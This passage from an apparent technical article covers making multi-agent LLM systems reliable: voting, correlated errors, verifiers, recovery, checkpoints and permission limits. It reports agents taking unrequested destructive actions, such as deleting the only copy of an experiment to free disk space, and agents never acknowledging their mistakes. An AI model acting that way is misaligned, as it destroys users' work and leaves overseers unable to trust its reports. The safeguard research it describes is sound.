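Before counting votes, the system also rejects any response that exceeds 750 tokens, has the wrong format, or gives a position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. About one in 1,000 short responses was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where there should have been only one under the strategy, and went back and forth until it ran out of tokens.

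Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, because they estimated it would be the cheapest of the proprietary models they tested. It completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote at a step goes to one of two answers, the right one with probability p or a wrong one with probability q = 1 − p. Each vote raises or lowers the right answer's lead by one, and voting stops when the lead reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler bets one coin at a time until she is k coins up or k coins down.

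Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, however long it is. Every winning sequence has exactly one losing mirror image, so the right answer is (p/q)ᵏ times as likely to win as to lose. Its chance of winning is therefore:

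pᵏ / (pᵏ + qᵏ) = 1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵏ)

The chance of getting all s steps right is the chance of getting one step right raised to the power s. With 99% accuracy per vote, q/p is 1/99, so requiring a lead of three votes gives a wrong answer about once in 970,000 steps. A 20-disk puzzle would then have 1.08 wrong steps on average and a 34% chance of having none. Requiring a lead of four votes gives a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps, which raises the chance of a perfect run to 99%.

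| Required lead | 90% accuracy per vote | 99% accuracy per vote | 99.9% accuracy per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | about 0% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Longer jobs need only slightly more votes per step. The average number of votes per step is roughly k/(p − q), or about 4.1 for a lead of k = 4 at 99% accuracy. At that accuracy, each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong choice 99 times less likely, so a job a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

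Voting on larger pieces of work would cost far more. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one call in 23,000 would get them all right. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost would rise by nearly the same factor, because most calls would produce a sequence of moves that matches no other.

### What the method needs

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well because the strategy is known in advance and every step has the same form and exactly one right move. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program could solve the puzzle, and use it only to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They also had agents split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on how to split them. The agents solved every five-digit problem and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit ones, but those problems also have a single right answer.

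Two good summaries of a contract will rarely match word for word, so a system can't hold a vote by simply counting identical answers. Code has the same problem, because there are many ways to write a correct program. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that voting among five samples improved results by only 2.0 percentage points on a programming benchmark and 0.5 on a function-calling benchmark.

Voting also helps little if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 Hanoi steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong twice. But in the full run, step 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. In the two wrong responses that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Both responses chose this illegal move but gave different resulting positions, so their votes went to different answers. If the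 positions had matched, the vote would have been closer.

### Steps where the wrong answer wins

If a model is right 40% of the time at some step and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%, collecting more votes makes the result worse. Voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten selects it less than 2% of the time.

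Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle where red and blue checkers have to swap sides on a one-dimensional board. OpenAI's o4-mini almost never went wrong on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few. These are its success rates on whole puzzles:

| Method | 11 of each colour (143 moves) | 12 of each colour (168 moves) |
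|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 14% | 0% |
| One call per step, with voting | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

LEAD has the model generate the next step several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they don't, the model works out eight steps at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and LEAD chooses the disputed step by a vote among these longer answers. This can help because a model sometimes gets a hard step right when it reaches it from an easier one. For a puzzle with 12 checkers of each colour, LEAD uses about 5.6 million tokens, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting.

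A check that takes much less computation might have caught many of these errors. On two of the hardest steps, o4-mini's main mistake was to drop one red checker when copying a long row. Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether MAKER's rules for discarding responses would catch errors that a model makes confidently. But a program that counts the checkers would reject these answers, just as MAKER rejects a position with a missing disk. The right answer could then win the vote even if it was uncommon.

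### Do different models make different mistakes?

Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps varied widely between models, which suggests using a second model as a check. Much of the other evidence is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

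Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick them. It is more worrying that models with higher accuracy shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

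This greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. If two independent judges are each wrong 8% of the time, both will be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases. The second judge would therefore miss about 60% of the first one's errors, so c in the verifier formula would be about 40%, rather than the 92% its accuracy suggests.

A common summary of this is the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges ρ was 0.56, so they provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number to 3.8, but the majority vote was 91.5% accurate, slightly below the original three's 93.3%, because weaker judges make more mistakes as well as different ones. On a second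 set of 300 pairs, where the leading models were less accurate, the expanded panel scored 71.3% and the original three scored 68.0%.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since the right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the sentences were those the annotators disagreed about most. Legal exam questions leave less room for interpretation, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%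 on them, below the best single model's 90.5%.

These results all come from answering questions, but errors also cluster in agent loops. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) studied cases in which a model read every fact correctly but still chose the wrong action. Among 14 fast models, 56% of these errors occurred in situations where at least seven of the models failed this way, compared with 16% expected by chance. GPT-6.1, allowed to deliberate, was right 88% of the time overall but only 40% of the time in the 141 situations that all 14 got wrong. The contrast with Checkers Jumping may arise because copying slips depend on the particular model, while most models are prone to the same plausible but wrong choices.

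### Which results to check

When checking every result is impractical, one option is to check only those that agents disagree about. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, works out when this is a mistake. In the paper's model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time, so the majority is wrong in 1.96% of cases. If in one case out of ten the agents all rely on the same bad evidence, which makes each of them wrong 80% of the time, the majority's overall error rate rises to 11.57%.

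A verifier that uses other evidence and has a 2% error rate could bring the overall error rate down to 2% by checking every case. But if the bad evidence in 10% of cases always misleads the verifier too, the verifier will be wrong in all of those cases and in 2% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 100% = 11.8%, slightly worse than with no verifier.

If a team has a good verifier but can afford to check only about a quarter of the cases, checking the closest votes reduces errors to 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for checking at random. If the bad evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, random checks do better, leaving 9.41% of results wrong compared with 9.98% for checking the closest votes. In that case, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and checking unanimous votes first works best, leaving 6.73% of results wrong. These figures are calculated from assumed error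 rates, not measured on real agents. A team could find out which case it is in by having people check samples of both its unanimous and its disputed results.

### Tests, step scorers and model judges

Running the software is often the best check, because broken software will usually fail however well the agent describes it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, gives every step its own tests and runs them on a copy of the agent's files in a separate container. Most of these tests also cover what earlier steps built. Otherwise, an agent could pass the fifth step by breaking something from the second. The benchmark uses the tests to grade agents, but a harness could use similar tests to decide whether to start the next step.

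Tests miss whatever their authors didn't think of. If every test invoice is in dollars, a program that ignores the currency will pass them all. The gates in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline had a similar limit because they needed the correct numbers to compare with.

Reasoning steps often have no test to run, so developers also use process reward models, which score each step. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) lists three usual sources for these scores: a model trained to predict them, a language model acting as judge, and Monte Carlo rollouts. With rollouts, the system continues from the step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. A wrong step can therefore get a good score if the model usually recovers from it. Human labels avoid that problem but take a lot of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026)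 uses labels for every step in software and computer-use runs, but only for the first mistake in scientific runs.

*Verifiable Process Rewards* scores each action by checking whether it matches what a program that can already solve the task would have done. This gives reliable scores for training, but it's less useful as a check in a deployed product, because a company that has such a program could often use it instead of the model.

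Model judges are the most flexible verifiers because they can assess any text, but they tend to approve errors they would have made themselves. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

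Adding more judges may not catch more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected cases in which a grading model called Jev was confident but disagreed with the reference label. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 82 of 83 such cases. The sample was chosen to be difficult, and a few of the labels may be wrong, but a second check is supposed to catch errors like these. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Letting judges debate lowered accuracy.

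A judge is most useful when it has evidence that the agent didn't use. For example, a judge that checks the contract can catch a wrong price in a purchase order, while a stronger judge that sees only the purchase order may miss it.

### Requiring a source for every stored fact

A judge can check a price against the contract only if there is a record of which contract the price came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that every item an agent stores in memory carry its source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, and a record of how the text has changed. Without these details, a later check can examine only the item's text, not what it was based on.

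In the earlier purchase order example, if the message giving the $40 unit price had cited both the contract and its amendment and marked the price as an inference, the second agent could have opened the amendment and checked for a signature before ordering.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) requires the system to return nothing unless each claim in its answer has support in a stored source. The system also keeps the original sources separate from its own inferences, so a wrong inference can't overwrite the evidence. Under such a rule, the system will sometimes return nothing when it could have answered correctly, for the same reason that a strict verifier raises false alarms.

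Facts can also stop being true after an agent has stored them. An agent might store the verdict that a supplier is approved because its insurance is valid, then use that verdict months after the insurance has expired. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has the agent record the reasons for each verdict and check them before using the verdict again. In the main experiment, this was nearly as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer verification calls. The method can't detect changes in reasons that the agent didn't record.

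Keeping sources has weaknesses too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that someone who can forge the record of where a fact came from can make a false claim look established. A genuine source can also be wrong or out of date. An answer based on a withdrawn refund policy would still satisfy a citation rule, because the policy does contain the claim. A language model that checks whether a source supports a claim may also misread the source in the same way as the agent that cited it.

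## Recovering from errors and limiting the damage

Checks miss some errors, so a system also needs a way to recover. Take the summary that gives a deadline as 15 May instead of 15 March. First, a person or program has to notice the error, perhaps because a customer complains about a late reminder. Then they have to trace the wrong date back to the summary and correct it there. They also have to discard the plan and email drafts that used the wrong date, or the system will keep sending reminders in May. Finally, the company has to write to the customers who already received the wrong date.

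### Noticing the mistake

Early evidence on self-correction, where a model finds and fixes its own mistakes, was discouraging. Wang and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for the point that a verifier adds little if it has only the information the worker had.

More recent agents still miss many of their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examines 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and several open models on software, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it in about one run in seven.

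Noticing a mistake was quite separate from recovering from it. In software tasks, agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because tests exposed errors and confirmed fixes. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. The paper treats this contrast as tentative because the samples are small, and the terminal tasks may have been harder. Still, it suggests that giving an agent tests to run helps more than telling it to be careful.

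The labels for individual steps show that agents can also stop making new errors without recovering from earlier ones. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning could explain the increase, but so could difficult stretches of a task that produce several mistakes in a row. At those rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts only about two steps on average, so agents soon start acting sensibly again. But the annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so sensible work on the wrong file counts as correct. In 84.1% of the failed runs in these two domains, the last step had no error of its own.

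Outside judges are also unreliable triggers for recovery. On terminal runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failures and had an F1 score of 87.2%, which combines the share of failures found with the share of flags that are right. However, three quarters of the runs had failed, so a program that flagged every run would have scored 85.7%. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 also flagged about 80% of the correct runs, so a harness that started a recovery at each flag would interrupt most of them.

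### Rerunning with a correction

*AgentDebug* automates the next part of recovery. It finds the root cause and gives the agent instructions for correcting it. It sorts errors into five groups: memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. An agent shopping online might forget the price limit (memory), misjudge its progress (reflection), choose a search that can't find the product (planning), enter an invalid command (action) or lose its connection to a tool (system).

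The project tested this on annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA. It reports 17% higher accuracy than the strongest baseline at finding the responsible step, and 24% higher accuracy at getting the whole diagnosis right. Feedback based on these diagnoses raised task success by 26% in relative terms, so an agent that solved 40% of its tasks would solve about 50%. *AgentDebugX*, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues, presents a follow-up toolkit that arranges the work as a loop of detecting, attributing, recovering and rerunning.

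Some of the gain from any rerun is luck, because a model can take a different path on its second attempt. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much luck alone achieves. They collected 536 failed runs on web tasks from three agent-team frameworks, all running DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tried six ways of repairing them:

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
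| Restart with no information about the failure | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Restart after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Restart with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Return to the last step and intervene | 1 | 1.31% |
| Return to a random step and intervene | 1 | 3.73% |
| Return to a suspicious step and intervene with guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than simply trying again. Both gave the team feedback on its final answer, which may contain little information about the step that went wrong.

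The most successful method repaired only one in five failures. It has a model judge each step as the team completes it. When a step looks suspicious enough, the system pauses the run and rebuilds it up to that point from recorded results. It then gives the agent an instruction that fits the symptom, such as telling an agent that has been repeating itself to take an action that makes progress. Luan and colleagues didn't test the choice of step separately from the instruction, so either could explain most of the gain. They also used the method only on failed runs, so it's unclear how often it would spoil a run that was going well.

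Another approach is to run a task several times and keep the best attempt. *Locating Hidden Failures* trained a small model called Scout on its step labels and used it to choose among complete runs. With five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, success rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. With about three runs per task on SWE-bench, it rose from 75.6% to 78.0%. This method discards failed runs instead of repairing them, so it suits work in a sandbox. Outside one, an agent that emails customers during each attempt would send five sets of emails before Scout chose a run.

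### What a successful rerun shows about the cause

If a failed run succeeds after someone edits one step, that step did not necessarily cause the failure, because the new run might have succeeded without the edit. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed.

A rerun can even succeed without solving the original problem. In one case, the agents had to find how often it snows on New Year's Eve in Chicago, but the pages they retrieved lacked the data. When they started again without guidance, they answered 30% based on general weather patterns, and said so. The answer happened to be right, so the benchmark counted the run as repaired.

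*DoVer* (2025) tests whether a step blamed for a failure caused it. It edits the message, plan or tool call at that step, reruns the system, and measures whether the agents make more progress. The same step also has to be rerun without the edit, because the agents might do better on a second run by chance.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds this control. The researchers built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and adjust stock. A second model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue on its own five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times as a placebo. They measure the repair's effect as the difference between the two success rates.

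Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 did best of the 13 models, raising success by 51.3 percentage points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the steps Grok 4.7 chose, the agent would have succeeded only about 4.5% of the time anyway. At randomly chosen steps, a plain replay succeeded 27.7% of the time, so a useless diagnosis could look moderately good without the placebo for comparison.

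In one run, the agent's only recorded fault was a missing or incomplete email to a customer about his compensation. Most models that tried to repair the run replaced the email at step 43. With most of these replacements, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead introduced an error by changing the refund just before the email from €2.66 to €12.26. All five continuations then failed, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

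When a replacement beats its placebo, the replacement caused the improvement. This is better evidence of a cascade than a label someone assigned by reading the record, because the agent regenerates every later step and those steps change. But the result doesn't identify the origin, because correcting a later step can also save the run, as in the museum example. Canale and Soulis accept any repair that works and say a study of why agents fail would also need other labels.

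Some failures also have more than one cause, and for 5 of the 62 failures, no model repaired the run with a single action. All the agents in these failures ran on small models, and one model produced 41 of the runs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents.

### Why restoring a checkpoint often fails

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state. Restoring one is the standard way to recover a crashed program, but it leaves many agent errors in place. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. Claude judged from the records that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error began would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 runs, the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agent would have followed it again. In the other four, the error had also spread to shared state, which restoring the agent's own state doesn't cover.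 Nobody restored the runs to test these judgements.

The replays by Luan and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they rebuilt a failed run up to the step that annotators had marked and let it continue unchanged, the same failure returned in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the whole task. Reproducing a failure more often is useful for debugging, but a recovery system needs to avoid repeating it.

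Restoring a checkpoint also erases what the agent learned from the failure. If an agent takes an hour to discover that a supplier's website shows outdated prices, a checkpoint from before that hour won't include the discovery. The harness can add a short note about it to the restored context, preferably without the failed attempts, to avoid self-conditioning.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state also doesn't undo actions it has taken, such as emailing a customer or paying a supplier. Wang and colleagues warn that many frameworks don't record which actions have already taken effect, so a restored agent may repeat them. They cite two studies in which restored agents could repeat payments.

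### A payment that goes out twice

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 1042, for $4,800. The harness saves a checkpoint, and the agent sends the payment request with a string called a deduplication key. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment service returns the first result instead of paying again. The service makes the payment, but the connection drops before the agent receives the reply.

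If ordinary code now resends the saved request, the key matches and the supplier gets one payment. But if the harness restores the checkpoint, the model has to write the request again. Wang and colleagues explain that a model may produce a request with different wording or content, and a key derived from the original may then fail to match it. For example, the first request might describe the payment as "Invoice 1042" and the second as "March invoice 1042". What happens next depends on how the harness makes the key:

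| After the lost reply | Key | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code resends the saved request | Same | One payment of $4,800 |
| The model rewrites the request, and the key depends on its wording | Different | Two payments, $9,600 in total |
| The model rewrites the request, and the key depends on the invoice number | Same | One payment of $4,800 |
| The model also changes the amount to $4,300, and the key depends on the invoice number | Same | One payment of $4,800, which the agent may record as $4,300 |

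The harness should therefore base the key on the action that must happen only once, here the payment of invoice 1042. A key based only on the supplier's name would also block payment of next month's invoice.

The last row applies to a payment service that compares keys and ignores the rest of the request. The supplier gets the right amount, but the agent's accounts are now off by $500, and later steps may rely on them. Checking the payment service's record of past payments before the restored agent acts would prevent both this error and the double payment. The check takes one more request and doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

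A deduplication key doesn't help if the first payment was itself a mistake, such as $4,800 paid on a $480 invoice. The company then needs compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as requesting a $4,320 refund. Compensation is often incomplete. A supplier can refuse or take weeks to answer, and a customer who receives a correction to a wrong email may still remember the original. The refund request also needs its own key, or the agent could claim the money twice if a reply is lost.

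### Narrow permissions

When an error would be hard to undo, it is safer to limit what the agent can do. If the payment account in the example can send at most $5,000 a day, the second payment of $4,800 fails whatever its key. The limit works even if nobody knows why the agent tried to pay twice. It will also block payment of a genuine second invoice on the same day, so somebody will have to approve that payment.

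The case for narrow permissions rests on this kind of reasoning and on incidents such as the PocketOS deletion, not on controlled tests. Some measured evidence does support placing the limit outside the model. The audit in *Locating Hidden Failures* found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. An instruction to ask before doing anything dangerous would rarely have prevented these actions, because the agents gave no sign of regarding them as dangerous.

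Scanning commands for suspicious words would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. File system and database permissions apply no matter how the agent words a command.

### Confirmation before irreversible actions

When an agent's job requires a dangerous permission, the harness can pause before each use. Canale and Soulis tested this with language models as supervisors. Before every refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor received the run so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, and the supervisor wasn't told which.

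| Supervisor | Gain in success on failing runs | Interventions on good runs | Output tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | about 59,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | about 79,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | about 19,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | about 16,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | about 9,000 |

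Checking before irreversible actions clearly helped in this environment. The most effective supervisors also wrote the most. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote nearly seven times as much per run as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about 15 points higher.

Models that could explain failures well were not always as good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol's repairs raised success by 45.2 points when it read complete runs that it knew had failed, compared with 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read another document, so the agent could still make its mistake later. The other three models that did both jobs showed no significant difference between the two.

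Most products would have a much higher share of good runs than this test did. If only 5% of runs were heading for failure, a supervisor with Gemini 3.8 Flash's rates would intervene in about 12 runs in 100, and more than half of those would have succeeded anyway. Such unnecessary interventions did little harm in the simulated shop because the agent usually still finished the task. They would cost more if each one called in a person.

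Asking a person to confirm every such action takes far more attention. The runs averaged 17 confirmation points, so a company with 100 runs a day would face 1,700 requests, which would take about 14 hours at 30 seconds each. People who approve hundreds of routine refunds are also likely to stop reading the requests. A practical compromise is to let a model check every action and send a person only the few that are both irreversible and costly, such as refunds above $500. The threshold is a matter of judgement, since the experiment didn't include human reviewers.

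*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that approval gates may themselves fail when programmers implement the control logic incorrectly. For example, a gate might approve a list of emails and then let the agent add to the list before sending.

### Backups, staged release and stop rules

Backups make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible. In one run described in *Locating Hidden Failures*, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the contents of the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute, and the benchmark still scored the run as solved. Recovery would have taken a few minutes if there had been a recent copy that the agent's credentials couldn't reach. Restoring a backup loses any work done since it was made, so a system with nightly backups can still lose a day of work. Storing backups and occasionally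 practicing restores takes little money or staff time compared with human review, but a backup can't undo a payment or a sent message.

For actions that can't be undone, an agent can start with a small batch. Suppose an agent has to email 10,000 customers, and in 2% of such jobs the message contains a serious error. Sending everything at once produces an average of 200 wrong emails per job. If the agent instead sends 100 and waits a day before sending the rest, and replies reveal the error in four out of five faulty jobs, the average falls to about 42. This delays every job by a day, including the 98% that were fine. It also works only if signs of the error appear during the wait, and an email that gives a deadline two months too late wouldn't be caught in a day.

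Stop rules limit how long an agent can continue after going wrong. One developer surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* described agents that solved the task but kept calling a service until they hit its rate limit. Wang and colleagues judged that rules about stalling and stopping would have applied to 40% of their failed runs, compared with 33% for human review and 74% for an independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored. As with their checkpoint figures, they did not test whether these controls would have worked.

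A simple limit on the number of steps also ends some good runs. The software runs in *Locating Hidden Failures* averaged 28 steps, but the longest in the collection took about 200. A rule that counts only turns without new information, like the one suggested for the Alex Turner run, is less likely to end a good run. When a rule ends a run, the harness should list every action that changed something outside the agent, so somebody can decide what to undo.
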